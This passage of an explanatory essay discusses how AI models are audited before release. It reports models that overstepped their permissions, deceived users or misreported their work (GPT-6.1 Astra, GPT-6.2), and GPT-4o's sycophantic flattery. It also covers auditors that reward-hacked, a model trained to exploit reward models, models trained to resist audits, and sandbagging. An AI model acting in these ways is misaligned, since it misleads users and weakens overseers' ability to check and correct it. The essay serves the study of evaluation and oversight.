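2. The auditor invents a situation in which the problem could occur. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls.
3. It reads the target's response and tries variations.
4. It submits suspicious records for judgement.
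5. A separate judge model scores the records, and people read the most serious ones.

For example, the auditor might ask the target model to book a flight for no more than £500, then have the simulated booking site offer nothing under £520. If the target stops and asks, the auditor might make the trip more urgent or state the limit less prominently. If the target then books the flight, the auditor can restore the original wording to see which change mattered. A static test could include the £520 flight, but it would run the same scenario whatever the target did.

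The auditor creates the test inputs and the judge decides whether the results are failures. An audit can go wrong because the auditor never creates the situation that matters, or because the judge misclassifies what happened. Trying many variations also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, an audit that produces 200 harmless records will have at least one false finding about 87% of the time, so someone has to read each flagged record before treating it as a discovery.

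### What audits have found

In a pilot study of Petri, Anthropic's publicly available auditing tool, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave the tool 111 short descriptions of situations and ran it on 14 leading models. In the whistleblowing situations, the model being tested worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation, found evidence of wrongdoing and could decide to report it. Some models reported the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The researchers suggest that these models were following a familiar story pattern more than weighing harm. A developer writing a fixed test for whistleblowing would probably have used real wrongdoing and missed this behaviour.

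Also in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic, whose tests included its automated auditor, reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic said it aimed to understand the most concerning actions the models might take, not to estimate how often they would take them.

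OpenAI makes the same distinction in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment. Its auditing agents look for faults that neither ordinary use nor static evaluations reveal, and they test whether safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of that account, *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

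The reason is that a failure rate in use depends on two quantities:

```
rate in use = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model then fails
```

An audit can measure how often a model fails in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in real use. Suppose a model exceeds its budget in 40% of runs of a flight-booking scenario. If such situations make up 1 in 10,000 real tasks, the model will overspend on 4 tasks in 100,000. If they make up 1 in 10 million, it will overspend on 4 in 100 million. The audit results would be the same in both cases. The share of an auditor's scenarios that end in failure is even less informative about real use, because it rises as the auditor gets better at finding failures.

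Developers can use an adversarial audit to compare models, as Anthropic did when it suppressed evaluation awareness in one model and compared its behaviour with that of three others. But an adaptive auditor may push one model harder than another. To estimate how often a behaviour found in an audit occurs, a developer could search for it in simulated deployment or in records of real use. OpenAI therefore treats static evals, observations of real use and adversarial audits as complementary.

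### Testing the auditors

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may be weak. Researchers can tell which by planting a fault and checking whether the auditor finds it, as mutation testing does to measure a test suite.

Rosu and Wang gave target models secret instructions to behave in particular ways, then trained auditors to discover them. In one early attempt, they rewarded the auditor for producing records that a judge found concerning, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they rewarded it for deciding correctly whether a target had a planted behaviour, it learned to announce conclusions that its investigation had not established. In both cases the auditor was reward hacking, which is a reason not to judge an audit by how many alarming records it produces.

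The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include innocent targets in training to keep false accusations rare. When innocent targets made up half the training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false accusations. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for audit quality.

Realism was much worse. The trained auditor's score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as the 13.1 for Opus 4.6. Realism matters because artificial scenarios can make a model aware that it is being evaluated. Planted behaviours also differ from natural ones, much as planted faults differ from real bugs. A secret instruction may be easier to uncover than a habit that a model picked up in training, although Rosu and Wang's auditor also worked on some targets whose behaviour came from training.

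Models that hide their behaviour are harder to audit. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which the kinds of auditing systems developers use largely failed against models that researchers had trained to resist them. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence about a model that hides its behaviour, the case that most worries many safety researchers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

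Finding a problem in testing helps only if it affects the decision to release the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review, describes what the company knew before the release.

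The evidence before release pointed in different directions:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Static evals, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific eval for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

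OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but released it because the user trial was favourable. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial used real people asking real questions, so it avoided the artificiality of simulated users. But it relied on users' approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people tend to like being flattered. A larger trial with the same measure would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI believes that the sycophancy itself had a similar origin. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thinks the combined changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

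Hands-on testing only partly identified the problem. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. They did not recognize how much harm the change could do. A standard sycophancy eval could have given a clearer warning, but the release process did not include one. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company said that it would add sycophancy evals.

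Testers' vague doubts about an update can be useful evidence even if most prove unfounded. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 40 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so only about 17% of the updates they doubted would be faulty. That is too low to conclude that an update is bad, but it is more than three times the usual risk and could well justify another week of testing. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so its review can't show whether acting on every such doubt would be sensible.

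OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. Under this promise, testers' opinions, which had only been advice, could block a release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as it had planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation or for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

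Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. None of the published accounts gives a rate for either problem.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* similarly reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If a test records only whether a model finished its task, one that exceeds its permissions to finish may score higher than one that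 stops and asks. The test also has to check whether the model stayed within its permissions and told the user accurately what happened.

The evidence in this case doesn't show that intensive final testing caught what the standard suite had missed. The reports attribute the findings to internal testing without identifying the tests. Both problems were also regressions, and OpenAI's static evals for its next models, GPT-6.2, cover both. If the company was already running similar evals in September, its standard suite could have found the problems by itself.

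News organisations variously called the decision a delay, a shelving and a cancellation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions in the GPT-6 series. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both may have come from that further training.

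The new models still had some problems with honesty. OpenAI reports, in passages thezvi quotes from the card, that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evals, particularly those with agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted when they refuse.

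OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released two others that were worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. These decisions may be consistent. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much more frequent or serious, and that model also had trouble staying within its permissions. Outsiders can't check this without the rates for all the models on the same tests.

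thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the evals grow more misleading and the challenge harder with each generation. That is a reasonable concern, but evaluation awareness can lower scores as well as raise them, so equal scores alone don't reveal whether real behaviour has become better or worse.

### Time, access and false alarms

METR's investigation of a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI shows how much work it can take to examine AI agents closely. It was not a pre-release test, but testers before release face similar quantities of text. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators had AI models read most of them. They started with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, had OpenAI raise it to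 400 million, and spent about $400,000 on computing.

The investigators had little time to check the results. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their first visit lasted two days, and two further visits brought the total to six days. They acknowledged that their AI assistants had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the assistants' reports often lacked important details, contained errors or were overconfident.

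Time pressure creates other risks. Bloomberg reports that some 2026 security tests of AI models reached live outside systems because testers had misconfigured the tests' isolation.

An outside tester's results also depend on how much access the developer allows. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment by two Anthropic teams, offers some evidence of this. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It learned to do whatever it believed these programs would rate highly, including behavior it had never been rewarded for. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model as an ordinary customer would,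 did not.

This fits the view that access matters, but the restricted group had only one team, so the result could also reflect that team's skill or luck. If access is decisive, a failed search by outsiders is weak evidence of what a tester inside the company would find.

Transluce and the three other outside organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 will get much more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI said it would offer model checkpoints (saved versions), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.

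Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, emphasises the restrictions. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed. METR's standard is that independent testers should ideally have access comparable to an employee studying similar questions. The assessments still have some value, but their reports will be hard to interpret unless they state what the assessors could not examine.

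False alarms take up reviewers' time. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which an AI reviewer caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' records. But it raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about three in five flagged records were innocent. The detection rate for sandbagging in the same study was 71% to 81%, and all the sandbagging cases were artificial.

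The share of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the misbehaviour is. Suppose a reviewer catches 98% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

| Bad records in 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 900 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 98 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, but it produces more false alarms for each real case as developers make a fault rarer. At ten minutes per alarm, people would need about 183 hours to find the 98 bad records in the third row. Testers can reduce this work by having a second, independent reviewer check each alarm, but they will miss any real failures that the second reviewer rejects.
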